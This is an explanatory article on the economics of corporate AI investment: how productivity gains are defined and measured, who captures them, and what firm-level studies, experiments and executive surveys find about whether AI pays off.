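# Does corporate AI investment pay off, and why do returns differ between sectors?

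## What counts as economic value from AI, and who can receive it

Companies in every sector now spend money on artificial intelligence (AI). They subscribe to chatbots and coding assistants, build their own systems and train staff to use them. Economists disagree about whether this spending makes companies more productive, more profitable or more valuable to their shareholders. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from the word "value", which can mean more output per worker, higher profits, lower prices for customers or better wages. An AI project can produce any one of these without the others.

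Most of the companies concerned only use AI. Those that sell models, chips or computing time matter here because what they charge reduces the users' gains.

A typical corporate user spends little on AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives of US firms around the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The median firm expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. The mean was $8.3 million, because a few very large firms spend far more than the rest. Among firms with at least 500 employees, the median was $300,000.

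### Investment, adoption and exposure

AI investment means all the money and staff time a firm puts into AI, including subscriptions, software, data, training, and redesigning jobs around the tools. Large firms in the executives' survey planned to put 55% of their 2026 AI budgets into operations such as subscriptions and training, 31% into developing systems in-house, and 13% into hardware. Accountants usually record subscriptions and training as expenses in the year they occur, so much AI investment never appears as an asset on the balance sheet.

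The supplier's invoice may also leave out much of the customer's effort. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, describes how the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it about 200,000 pages of the firm's own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant, but the work was in deciding which of three million documents were worth giving it.

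AI adoption is the bare fact that a firm uses AI, however little it spends. Researchers establish that fact in very different ways:

- Baslandze and colleagues count any spending on AI in the past twelve months, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Codebook*, so in their data adoption and investment blur together.
- Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, count firms whose managers report using "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in at least part of the business, a wording that takes in much older software.
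- Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, search the calls in which listed companies present their results to investors, and count a firm once two quarterly calls in a row contain evidence that it is deploying AI.
- *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) dates adoption from a firm's first enterprise contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

A firm could easily count as an AI adopter under one of these rules but not another, which is one reason published counts of AI-using firms conflict. Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the choice of rule can also lead researchers to different conclusions about the economic effects.

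*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) defines a firm's exposure to AI as the extent to which its staff perform tasks that generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) can do, measured before the technology arrived. Exposure therefore doesn't depend on whether the firm uses AI. A translation agency that uses no AI is still highly exposed, while a roofing company has hardly any exposure even if it adopts AI by buying a chatbot subscription. The concept is useful because managers choose whether and how much to use AI, but they did not choose their mix of tasks with generative AI in mind. However, an estimate of the effect of exposure averages over firms that adopted AI and firms that never did, which dilutes any effect of adoption.

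### Measuring the result

Take a firm with yearly revenue of $100 million. It pays $40 million in wages to 400 staff, spends $50 million on other costs and keeps $10 million as profit. (All sums below are in millions unless they carry a dollar sign.)

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. Studies of firms often measure it as revenue per employee, which is $250,000 in this example. Others use value added, which is revenue minus what the firm buys from other firms. If all 50 of other costs are such purchases, value added is also 50, or $125,000 per employee. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI raises revenue per employee by about 4% and value added per employee by 3.4%.

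Labour productivity has a well-known weakness, which Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, sets out: two firms with the same technology can differ in output per worker merely because one of them uses more capital. Economists call a rise in capital per worker capital deepening. To get around it they use total factor productivity (TFP), which sets output against all inputs together. In the common Cobb-Douglas form,

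TFP = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c),

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and M purchased materials and services. The exponents weight each input by how strongly output responds to it. TFP is a residual, the part of output that the inputs do not explain, and Syverson calls it in some ways "a measure of our ignorance". A firm's unrecorded spending on data or training will show up in it as if it were pure efficiency.

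Prices also make productivity hard to measure. Researchers rarely know how many units a firm made, so they use its revenue, usually adjusted for inflation in its industry. A firm that can charge more because its rivals are weak then looks more productive, even if it doesn't produce more. TFP measured this way is called revenue-based TFP.

Baslandze and colleagues use a simpler version, without purchased inputs, to split the growth of labour productivity in two:

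Δln(Y/L) = α × Δln(K/L) + Δln(A).

The K/L term is capital deepening, weighted by capital's share of income, α, which they set between 0.20 for low-skill services and 0.40 for manufacturing and construction. A is revenue-based TFP. Capital deepening accounted for about 15% of the gain that executives' answers implied. That share is low partly because of the bookkeeping described above, in which a chatbot subscription is not part of K, so any gain from it is counted in A. Aldasoro and colleagues use "capital deepening" more loosely. They attribute their 4% gain to it mainly because output per worker rose while employment did not fall.

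Owners care about two other measures, profit margin and market value. Profit margin is profit as a share of revenue, 10% for the example firm. Market value is what investors would pay for the firm today. It depends on the future profits they expect, so it can rise long before a gain appears in the accounts. Analysts often restate market value as a valuation multiple, the price per unit of yearly earnings. At a multiple of 20, the example firm is worth 200. They also use Tobin's q, which is market value divided by the value of the firm's assets.

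### One firm, four outcomes

Now the firm buys an AI system for 0.5 a year. With it, 380 people can do the work of 400, which would save 2.0 in wages, or 1.5 after paying for the AI. The firm's market and its staff determine what happens to that 1.5.

| | Before | A: firm keeps the gain | B: competition cuts prices 1.5% | C: remaining workers win raises | D: staff save time, nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
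| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Wages | 40 | 38 | 38 | 39.5 | 40 |
| Other costs, with AI | 50 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Profit | 10 | 11.5 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Profit margin | 10% | 11.5% | 10.2% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Staff | 400 | 380 | 380 | 380 | 400 |
| Revenue per employee | $250,000 | +5.3% | +3.7% | +5.3% | no change |
| Value added per employee | $125,000 | +4.2% | +1.1% | +4.2% | −1.0% |
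| Average pay | $100,000 | no change | no change | +3.9% | no change |

In Case A the owners are 15% better off, and every performance measure shows that AI has paid off. An economist who has only revenue and headcount could not distinguish Case C from Case A, but the owners in Case C have gained nothing because raises for the remaining 380 people absorbed the whole 1.5.

The gain is harder to measure in Case B. The firm makes the same goods with the same smaller staff as in Case A, but its customers now pay 1.5 less, so the measured productivity gain falls from 5.3% to 3.7%. Measured by value added, the gain nearly disappears. An economist can recover the missing part by adjusting revenue with the industry's price index if all the firm's rivals cut prices too, but not by using unadjusted revenue.

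To calculate the change in TFP, we weight each input by its share of the original revenue. In Case A, labour falls 5% with a weight of 0.4 and purchases rise 1% with a weight of 0.5, so total input falls about 1.5% for the same output and TFP rises by about that much. In Case B, physical efficiency improves just as much, but revenue falls by 1.5%, so revenue-based TFP does not change before any price adjustment. In Case C, the result depends on how labour is measured. Syverson notes that some researchers use the wage bill instead of headcount, on the reasoning that better workers earn more. The raises then count as extra labour, and the 1.5% TFP gain disappears.

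In Case D, everyone works faster but profit falls, because the firm pays 0.5 for the AI, keeps all 400 people and sells no more than before. KPMG's ninety minutes a day could belong to this case or any of the others, since a report of time saved doesn't show what people did with the time. When asked directly in the executives' survey, executives put the 2025 gain in labour productivity from AI at 1.8% on average, but their separate answers about revenue and employment implied only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects revenue that has yet to arrive and quality improvements that sales figures miss. They may be right, but executives at a firm that stayed in Case D permanently would give the same pair of answers.

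All four cases hold output fixed, so they leave out growth. Suppose the firm kept its 400 staff and could sell the extra work they now have time for at the old price. Revenue would rise to 105.3, and if other costs rose in proportion, profit would reach about 12.1, more than the firm would make by cutting jobs. Many firms seem to hope for something like this, since the executives ranked production efficiency as their strongest motive for investing in AI and lower labour costs near the bottom.

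Whether AI pays therefore depends on the measure and the party. Shareholders do well in Case A, customers in Case B and the remaining staff in Case C. The seller of the AI receives 0.5 in every case, including Case D.

### Creating value and capturing it

Writers on business strategy distinguish value creation from value capture. Value creation is the difference between what customers are willing to pay for a product and the opportunity cost of the resources that go into it, meaning what those resources could earn elsewhere. Value capture is the share of that value each party keeps. Garcia Castro and Aguilera (2013) explain that customers capture more when the price they pay falls, suppliers when they can charge the firm more, and the firm when it raises its own price or lowers its costs. Workers count as suppliers. Cases A, B and C therefore create the same value and differ only in who captures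 it. The share of a cost saving that reaches customers as lower prices is called the pass-through, and in Case B it is 100% of the net saving.

The total economic value also depends on what happens to the twenty people who leave, whose wages of 2.0 are the firm's saving. If they quickly find equally good work, the economy gains their labour. But if they stay idle, much of the owners' gain in Case A is a transfer from them, which would not show up in the firm's accounts.

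Brandenburger and Stuart's *Value-Based Business Strategy* defines a firm's added value as, roughly, the value that would disappear if the firm did, and shows that under certain conditions the firm cannot capture more than that. To have positive added value, a firm must differ from its rivals in some way. An AI tool that every rival can buy on the same terms creates no such difference, however productive it is. KPMG's archive might, because competitors can license the assistant but not the archive.

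Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994) faced this problem with computers in *The Three Faces of IT Value*. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether computers paid off, and Hitt and Brynjolfsson suspected that those researchers were answering different questions. They tested three of these questions on the same data, from 367 large US firms between 1988 and 1992: whether computers raised output, whether they raised profits or share prices, and whether customers benefited. Computers raised output by more than they cost, even assuming computer capital cost 34% a year. Customers benefited substantially. Profits and shareholder returns showed no clear connection with computer spending. The three results are compatible because competition can pass gains on to customers, as in Case B.

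### Separating the effect of AI from the firms that choose it

To measure the value of AI to a firm, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not is misleading because of selection, meaning that adopters were often different to begin with. In the European and US data of Aldasoro and colleagues, 71% of AI users had a formal system for monitoring business performance, against 46% of other firms. Rice and Guerrini find that adopters were larger and growing faster before they adopted. Such differences can make AI look better than it is, but selection can also have the opposite effect. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) raises the possibility that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff find AI more attractive, which would make AI look worse than it is.

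The simplest remedy is to control for observable differences between firms. Aldasoro and colleagues find that AI users have about 16% higher revenue per employee than non-users among EU firms of the same country, sector, year, age group and size class. When they also control for assets, profitability, debt and investment, the gap drops to 2.8%, so most of the apparent benefit came from other differences between firms that use AI and firms that don't.

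Unrecorded differences between firms, such as a talented founder, need another method. Firm fixed effects compare each firm with its own past. If the example firm always earned $50,000 more per employee than its rivals, that constant lead drops out, and the method compares only the firm's change after adoption with the change at non-adopters over the same months. Rice and Guerrini do this for 1,296 adopters, each matched with a similar firm in the same sector that never adopted. The method cannot remove the effect of anything else that changes at the same time as adoption. For example, a new chief executive may buy AI and close loss-making branches in the same quarter. Rice and Guerrini list hidden restructuring of this sort among their caveats.

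An instrumental variable is an outside influence that leads some firms to invest more in AI and affects their results only through that investment. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, measures AI investment from employees' résumés and uses the supply of AI graduates from universities as the instrument. When demand for AI skills rose sharply, firms with ties to universities strong in AI could hire these graduates more easily, for reasons unrelated to how well the firms were doing. If those firms later grew faster, AI is a plausible cause, provided the universities did not help them in some other way.

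The whole method depends on that proviso, and no test can fully confirm it. Aldasoro and colleagues match each EU firm with the five most similar US firms and treat it as an adopter if most of the five use AI. Their headline figure is 4.1% with controls, but 15.6% without them. The second figure is almost the same as the raw gap, so most of the reduction comes from the controls. This is unsurprising, because the match relies on the EU firm's own traits, including whether it innovates and whether it monitors its performance. A well-run EU firm is matched with well-run US firms, which tend to use AI, so it is likely to be treated as an adopter. But good management may raise its productivity whether or not it uses AI.

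### Four views

Research on firms that use AI supports four views of whether the investment pays. The first is that adopting firms already benefit, as the 4% gain found by Aldasoro and colleagues suggests. The second is that most firms have seen little effect so far. Executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reported this for employment and productivity over the past three years. The third is that the gains come late, because a firm must first build up data, skills and new ways of working. Babina finds that productivity gains at US public companies build gradually over several years. The fourth is that the gains are real but go to customers, workers or the suppliers of the technology instead of the firms that invest.

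## The view that adopting firms already gain

The case for this view starts with individual tasks, where researchers can rule out selection by giving AI to some workers at random and withholding it from others. They can rarely do this with whole companies. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, Imas describes the evidence on tasks as mixed but leaning heavily towards gains. It is harder to show that these gains carry through to the firm's accounts.

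### Experiments on tasks

The best-known results date from 2023 and concern tools that are now several generations old. Noy and Zhang studied about 450 professionals writing press releases and similar documents, and gave some of them ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40% less time and their work was about 18% better in quality, according to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that argues for light regulation. Peng and colleagues found that programmers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, built a small web server 55.8% faster.

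Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant in stages, so agents who did not yet have it could serve as the comparison group. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced agents improved by 30 to 35%, while the most skilled gained little.

Tests on ordinary work have given more mixed results. In three randomised trials covering nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Cui and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the number of completed code changes by 26%. However, the share of software builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra output may have been trial and error. In 2025 the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They were 19% slower with AI,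 but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown was measured in a small sample using the tools of that time, but the misjudgement suggests that surveys in which people estimate their own gains may be unreliable.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, published in 2026, comes closer to measuring what an organisation produces. Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each image. Imas reports that AI support cut readings from 109,692 to 61,248, while the number of cancers found at screening rose from 262 to 338. The rate of false alarms did not change. A hospital could use the reduction in readings to save money or screen more women without lowering the quality of the service.

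Accounting is a weaker but more commercial example. Choi and Xie found that accountants who used AI supported 18% more clients a week and closed monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. The accountants were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who chose it may have been quicker anyway.

### From faster coding to finished software

Programmers leave detailed electronic records, so software is the best place to see how much of a gain on one task reaches the finished product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes, calendar entries and tickets in Jira, a task-tracking program. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so they can compare the change at each firm after adoption with the change at other firms over the same period.

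The research covers both coding assistants, which make suggestions to a programmer, and agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. Both raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

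An earlier version of the study covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and found no significant rise in the number of features shipped. Jellyfish, which supplied the data and sells software for measuring engineering work, suggests several reasons. In many teams, writing code was never the slowest step. Engineers may also have spent the time they saved testing or fixing old defects, which improves the product without adding features. Jellyfish adds that many companies use AI for low-risk maintenance instead of the work customers pay for.

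The saved time does not seem to have gone into planning or strategy. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, classified about 17 million Jira tickets by type of work. Before AI, coding tools could readily help with 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks, such as tidying up existing code. After adoption, that share rose by one percentage point, so engineers were getting slightly more coding work, at least with the assistants of that period.

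Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measure how much of the gain is lost between writing code and releasing it. Coding activity rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and actual releases by 30%. They attribute the difference to the human work the process still requires, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

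A standard formula shows what such a low value means:

Y = (½ × C^r + ½ × H^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3.

Here Y is finished software, C is the coding that AI speeds up and H is human effort at the other stages. The equal weights are only an illustration. If C rises by 180% and H stays the same, Y rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y by no more than 26%, because people would still have to decide what to build and check that it works. A firm that wants more from its coding tools has to expand or speed up those other stages.

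A 30% rise in releases is still a large gain by the standards of most business investments, but more releases don't necessarily bring in more revenue. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

### The 4% gain at European firms

The broadest evidence on whole firms comes from Aldasoro and colleagues. They use the European Investment Bank's yearly survey of about 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and 800 in the United States, and combine it with the firms' financial statements. The data cover 2019 to 2024. Owners, chief executives or finance directors answer the survey, and the sample represents all 27 EU countries.

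The table gives two versions of Aldasoro and colleagues' results. In the first, a firm counts as an AI user if its manager reports using AI. In the second, they predict the firm's AI use from the matched US firms. Both control for the firms' finances, size, age, country, sector and year.

| Difference between AI users and other firms | Reported AI use | AI use predicted from US firms |
|---|---|---|
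| Revenue per employee | +2.8% | +4.1% |
| Number of employees | +7.9% | −1.2%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Average pay | +6.9% | +3.3% |
| Total wage bill | +13.5% | +2.4% |

(The percentages are approximate, since the regressions use logarithms.)

In the second version, AI raises a firm's output per worker without job cuts, and pay rises too, which would mean that staff receive some of the gain. Selection also affects the employment comparison. Firms that report using AI have about 8% more employees than comparable firms, but the difference disappears when AI use is predicted from data on US firms, so AI users were probably larger for other reasons.

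The 4.1% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 7.8%. It is a difference in level, which a firm would gain once rather than every year. Aldasoro and colleagues pool the survey years and compare different firms, so they do not observe the same firm before and after it adopts AI.

Large firms account for much of the average gain. The estimated gain is 7.9% for firms with at least 250 employees and 4.0% for those with 50 to 249, while the estimate for smaller firms is slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero. Aldasoro and colleagues think that larger firms can spread the cost of fitting AI into their operations over more output, and that they have better access to data and technical staff. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. When larger producers are given more weight, 45% of large firms use it,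 compared with 24% of firms with 10 to 49 employees.

The productivity gain associated with AI also varies with a firm's other investments. It is 5.9 percentage points larger for each additional percentage point of total assets that the firm invests in training, compared with 2.4 points for software and data and 0.7 for buildings. Spending on machinery or on research and development makes no detectable difference.

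To raise training spending by one percentage point of total assets, a company with 400 staff and assets of $100 million would have to spend another $1 million a year, or $2,500 per employee. Few firms are likely to spend that much to introduce a chatbot. Firms that do invest heavily in training may also be better managed, in which case training explains only part of their gains.

### Does the European comparison isolate AI?

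The prediction based on US firms serves as an instrumental variable, so it must be strongly correlated with the European firm's use of AI and linked to productivity only through that use.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses a stronger instrument, the date on which a firm was due to review its GitHub contract. The study follows about 5,400 large firms that already used GitHub's business software. Each had agreed its review date before GitHub launched Copilot, its coding assistant, for businesses in January 2023. The review gave GitHub an opportunity to sell Copilot, so firms with early review dates tended to adopt it sooner, for a reason unrelated to how well they were doing.

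Only some firms bought Copilot because of a review, so Raymond and Dillon have to scale up what they observe:

effect of adoption = effect of the review on hiring ÷ effect of the review on adoption.

A review made a firm 19.3 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot twelve months later and lowered its hiring of technical staff by 0.087 log points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the estimated effect of adoption on that hiring, a fall of 0.45 log points, or about 36%. The uncertainty range is wide, from 3% to 65%. In a simple comparison, adoption was instead associated with a 1.8% increase in the number of software engineers, because adopters had already been expanding.

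A firm that needs fewer new programmers may well be gaining from AI. But Raymond and Dillon measure employment, not output or profit, so they cannot tell whether these firms produced the same software at lower cost or produced less than they otherwise would have.

The European instrument is weaker. Aldasoro and colleagues match firms within the same sector and size class on four traits: investment per employee, whether the firm has issued shares or bonds, whether it innovates, and whether it formally monitors its performance. These traits are correlated with AI use. European firms with a monitoring system are 11 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar firms, and innovators are 6 points more likely. But the four traits, together with size, age, country, sector and year, explain only a fifth of the variation in AI use.

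The more serious problem is that well-run firms may be more productive with or without AI. The regression doesn't control for innovation or monitoring, so its estimate of AI's effect can include theirs.

The size of the estimate adds to this doubt. Aldasoro and colleagues put the prediction directly into the regression in place of the firm's own answer. Unlike Raymond and Dillon, they do not divide the result by the prediction's effect on actual adoption. If a positive prediction made a European firm 20 percentage points more likely to use AI, and AI were the only reason for the 4.1% difference in productivity, the effect on those additional adopters would have to be about 20%. An effect that large is hard to believe when many adopters use AI in only part of the business. Better management probably explains some of the 4.1%.

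Aldasoro and colleagues find that their result holds when they match each firm with three or seven US firms instead of five. The estimate ranges from 3.3% to 7.6% when they change how they account for differences between countries, sectors and years. All these versions use the same four traits, so they cannot rule out that differences in innovation or monitoring explain the result. Adding both to the controls would be a more informative test.

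The same weakness affects their finding that AI makes firms more innovative. Using the prediction from US firms, they estimate that AI raises the probability of introducing something new to the firm by 7.8 percentage points. But that prediction is based partly on whether the firm innovates, so the result is partly circular. The estimate based on reported AI use, 3.5 points, avoids this circularity but is still subject to selection bias.

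The survey also defines AI broadly, covering big data analytics, machine learning, the automation of routine office processes and even "algorithms". Four of the six survey years, 2019 to 2022, came before generative AI was in wide use. The estimate therefore mostly reflects forecasting, data analysis and older kinds of automation, and is poor evidence of what a firm gains from buying chatbot subscriptions today.

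It is unclear whether the broad definition makes the estimate too high or too low. A company that has analysed its data systematically for ten years has probably built up the staff and systems to profit from it, so a newcomer to AI should expect smaller gains. But the definition also counts a company with one minor analytics tool as an AI user, which pulls the average down. Today's tools are also far more capable than those most of these firms were using.

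The European data still make a modest gain at larger firms plausible, though they do not establish that AI caused it. The 2.8% difference based on reported AI use does not depend on the US comparison, but it may reflect differences between firms that existed before some of them adopted AI.

### US firms in the Census survey

Data from the US Census Bureau are more recent and use a clearer definition of AI, but they lack an instrument. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyse a nationally representative survey that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. In that period, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. These firms employed 32% of workers.

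About 57% of AI-using firms used it in three functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing, strategy or IT. Firms that used AI more broadly performed better. AI may pay off, with benefits that grow as a firm extends it to more of its work, or successful firms may have more money and attention to spare for AI projects. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

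Their answers on employment partly fit the European finding. Two-thirds of firms (66%) used AI to help staff do their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs. But when Bonney and colleagues related employment to different kinds of AI use, they found that using AI in business functions and investing in it for operations were both associated with falling employment. Use by individual workers was not, once the other two were taken into account.

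Firms may be adjusting by hiring less, which would reconcile these results. In the Copilot study, Raymond and Dillon found fewer new hires but no detectable change in the number of people leaving. A manager who leaves vacancies open because the remaining team can cope might truthfully report that AI had led to no job cuts. The owners would still save on wages, but more slowly.

Castellacci reviews 44 recent studies of AI in firms and, citing work by Calvino and Fontanelli, describes the estimated effects on productivity as positive on average but limited. Selection affects many of these estimates too.

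### New products and higher sales

A firm can also gain from AI by selling more, and productivity figures may miss this. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues reported in 2024 that US companies which invested more in AI during the 2010s grew faster in sales, employment and market value. The growth came mainly from new products. Because sales and staff increased together, revenue per employee, a measure of labour productivity, did not clearly change.

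Using the supply of AI graduates as an instrument gives some reason to think that AI caused the growth, but the growth was strongest at companies that were already large. The firms studied were also hiring specialists to build their own systems, and few companies that subscribe to a chatbot today are doing anything comparable.

Executives give a similar account of the newer tools. In the May 2026 version of their survey, Baslandze and colleagues find that gains in labour productivity come mainly from innovation and higher demand. This is a little surprising, since the same executives said their strongest motive for investing was production efficiency. Perhaps the savings they hoped for are harder to achieve than new sales. Managers may also find it easier to credit AI with a new product than with a slightly lower cost.

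Fang and colleagues ran seven experiments in online retail between autumn 2023 and summer 2024. Imas reports that customer-service chatbots increased sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions by 2.05%. These results are among the strongest evidence for this view because they measure what customers spent, and selection does not explain them.

Whether such a gain pays off depends on the profit per sale and the cost of the AI. If a retailer with yearly revenue of $100 million keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of sales, better product descriptions would add about $410,000 to its profit. The system would be well worth it at $50,000 a year but would lose money at $500,000. Some of the additional sales may also come from competing shops, in which case retailers as a whole would gain less than the experiments suggest.

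In an experiment with 640 small-business entrepreneurs in Kenya, however, access to an AI business adviser had no statistically significant average effect on revenue or profit after five months. Otis and colleagues gave some of the entrepreneurs access to the adviser through WhatsApp and gave the others a standard business guide. The adviser ran on GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

That average combined two opposite effects. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing well at the start improved their results by roughly 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly ended up 8 to 10% worse off. Everyone had the same tool, so the difference must lie in what they asked it, what it answered, or how they acted on the answers.

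Studies of firms that chose to adopt AI may measure a real average gain that other firms would not get. If well-run firms are more likely to adopt AI and also get more out of it, a struggling firm that copies them may gain nothing or even lose money.

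## The view that most firms have little to show so far

A sceptic can accept experiments showing that AI speeds up individual tasks and still doubt that AI investment pays off. The time saved may never improve a firm's financial results, and most people who see those results report that it has not. Their answers are the best evidence for this view, and are much stronger than the widely quoted claim that 95% of AI pilots fail.

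### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, between November 2025 and January 2026. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University each ran the survey in their own country. All four used standing panels whose surveys are mostly about sales, jobs and business conditions, so they are unlikely to attract only people with strong feelings about AI. None of the four institutions sells AI or advice about it.

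Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected the volume of sales per employee over the past three years. The possible answers were no effect, an increase of less than 5% or more than 5%, and a decrease of less than 5% or more than 5%. They asked about the number of employees in the same way.

| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use some form of AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
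| No effect on productivity so far | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| No effect on employment so far | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | over 90% |
| Expected effect on productivity, next three years | +2.3% | +1.9% | +0.9% | +0.9% | +1.4% |

(Larger firms count for more in every country except Australia. These figures come from the March 2026 revision. An earlier abstract by Yotzov and colleagues put the share reporting no effect at "over 80%", so both numbers are in circulation.)

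Yotzov and colleagues estimate that AI has raised productivity by 0.29% over three years and left employment unchanged. To calculate these averages, they count a change of less than 5% as 2.5% and a larger one as 7.5%.

The 89% includes firms that don't use AI. If all of those firms answered "no effect", then 58% of all firms use AI and report no effect on productivity. That is about 84% of AI users, slightly below 89% but still most of them. The average gain among users would be about 0.4%.

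Many of these firms may not use AI much. The executives surveyed spent an average of 1.5 hours a week using it, and 28% did not use it at all. American employees in a separate survey averaged 1.8 hours. A firm can therefore count as an AI user even if nearly all its work goes on as before. However, use is growing quickly. The share of British firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% during 2025.

The same executives expect much more from the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4%, employment falling 0.7% and output therefore rising about 0.8%. But 60% expect no effect on productivity. Yotzov and colleagues defend these forecasts by showing that executives in their panels are good at predicting their firms' sales and employment a year ahead. In one panel, however, firms that predicted 10 percentage points more sales growth than others grew only about 5 points faster. Executives are also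 more used to predicting next year's sales than the effect of a new technology, and nobody can check the AI forecasts until 2028 at the earliest.

### Irish firms and Danish pay records

Data that track firms over time can show gains that executives miss. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) uses data on Irish firms from 2013 to 2024. It matches firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, then estimates the difference in productivity at successive intervals after adoption to show when a gain arrives and whether it lasts. On average, the gains were small, delayed and short-lived.

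Firms had larger gains, which came sooner and lasted longer, when they used AI for marketing, business administration, computer security, workflow automation or decision support. Workflow automation includes robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive office tasks such as copying figures from one system to another.

These firms may have done better because they bought a tool for a definite purpose, or because they were better managed. A few uses can also look good by chance when researchers divide firms by many uses. Most of the period came before generative AI, so the Irish results are weak evidence about current tools.

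The short life of the average gain is a bigger problem for the optimistic view than its delay, because waiting does not help a firm if the gain then disappears. One more favorable explanation is that the comparison firms caught up by other means, in which case the adopters kept their improvement but no longer lead those firms.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers belonged to 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including software developers, accountants, customer-support staff and teachers. It compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and followed both groups until December 2024.

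Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. But they were already earning more before ChatGPT existed. After adjusting for this, Humlum and Vestergaard find an effect on earnings and hours close to zero, and can rule out an average effect larger than 2%. An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), set the limit at 1%. They find no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or reported saving more than an hour a day. Employment and total wages also changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

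These results suggest that Danish employers did not use chatbots to run the same business with noticeably fewer people, as in Case A in the first section, or share large gains through raises, as in Case C, since either should appear in the pay records. But the firms may have produced more with the same staff. Humlum and Vestergaard cannot test this because their revenue data end in 2022.

About 85% of users put the time they saved with AI into other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of those other tasks exist only because of AI. Checking AI output for quality, ethics or compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related work, and teachers reported spending time on detecting homework written by AI. A firm gains little if its staff save an hour on drafting and then spend it checking drafts. But most of the saved time may have gone to useful work that the firm would otherwise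 have done late or not at all.

Both datasets end in 2024, before agents that can carry out long tasks with little supervision came into wide use. They are good evidence that the early chatbots did not transform firms, but weaker evidence about what firms now gain from AI.

### Would an executive notice a gain of 1%?

Defenders of AI investment can reply that the executives are unable to see a small gain. In the example firm from the first section, with 400 staff and revenue of $100 million, a gain of 1% is worth $1 million in sales or the work of four people. One new customer could easily hide it. The executive would also have to separate the effect of AI from price changes, staff turnover and all the other changes over three years. An executive who can't tell whether AI had an effect may well answer that it had none.

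The reply is convincing for a gain of this size. If every firm using AI that answered "no effect" had gained 1%, the true average across all firms in the survey would be about 0.9% instead of 0.29%, which is still modest.

The idea that firms overlooked their gains is much less convincing for a gain of 4%, the figure that Aldasoro and colleagues found for European firms. For AI users to have gained that much on average, those who answered "no effect" must have missed gains of about 4.3%, equal to the work of 17 people in the example firm. Some finance directors might miss that, but most probably wouldn't. Timing could explain part of the gap, since a firm that had profited from data analysis for ten years would have nothing new to report for the last three.

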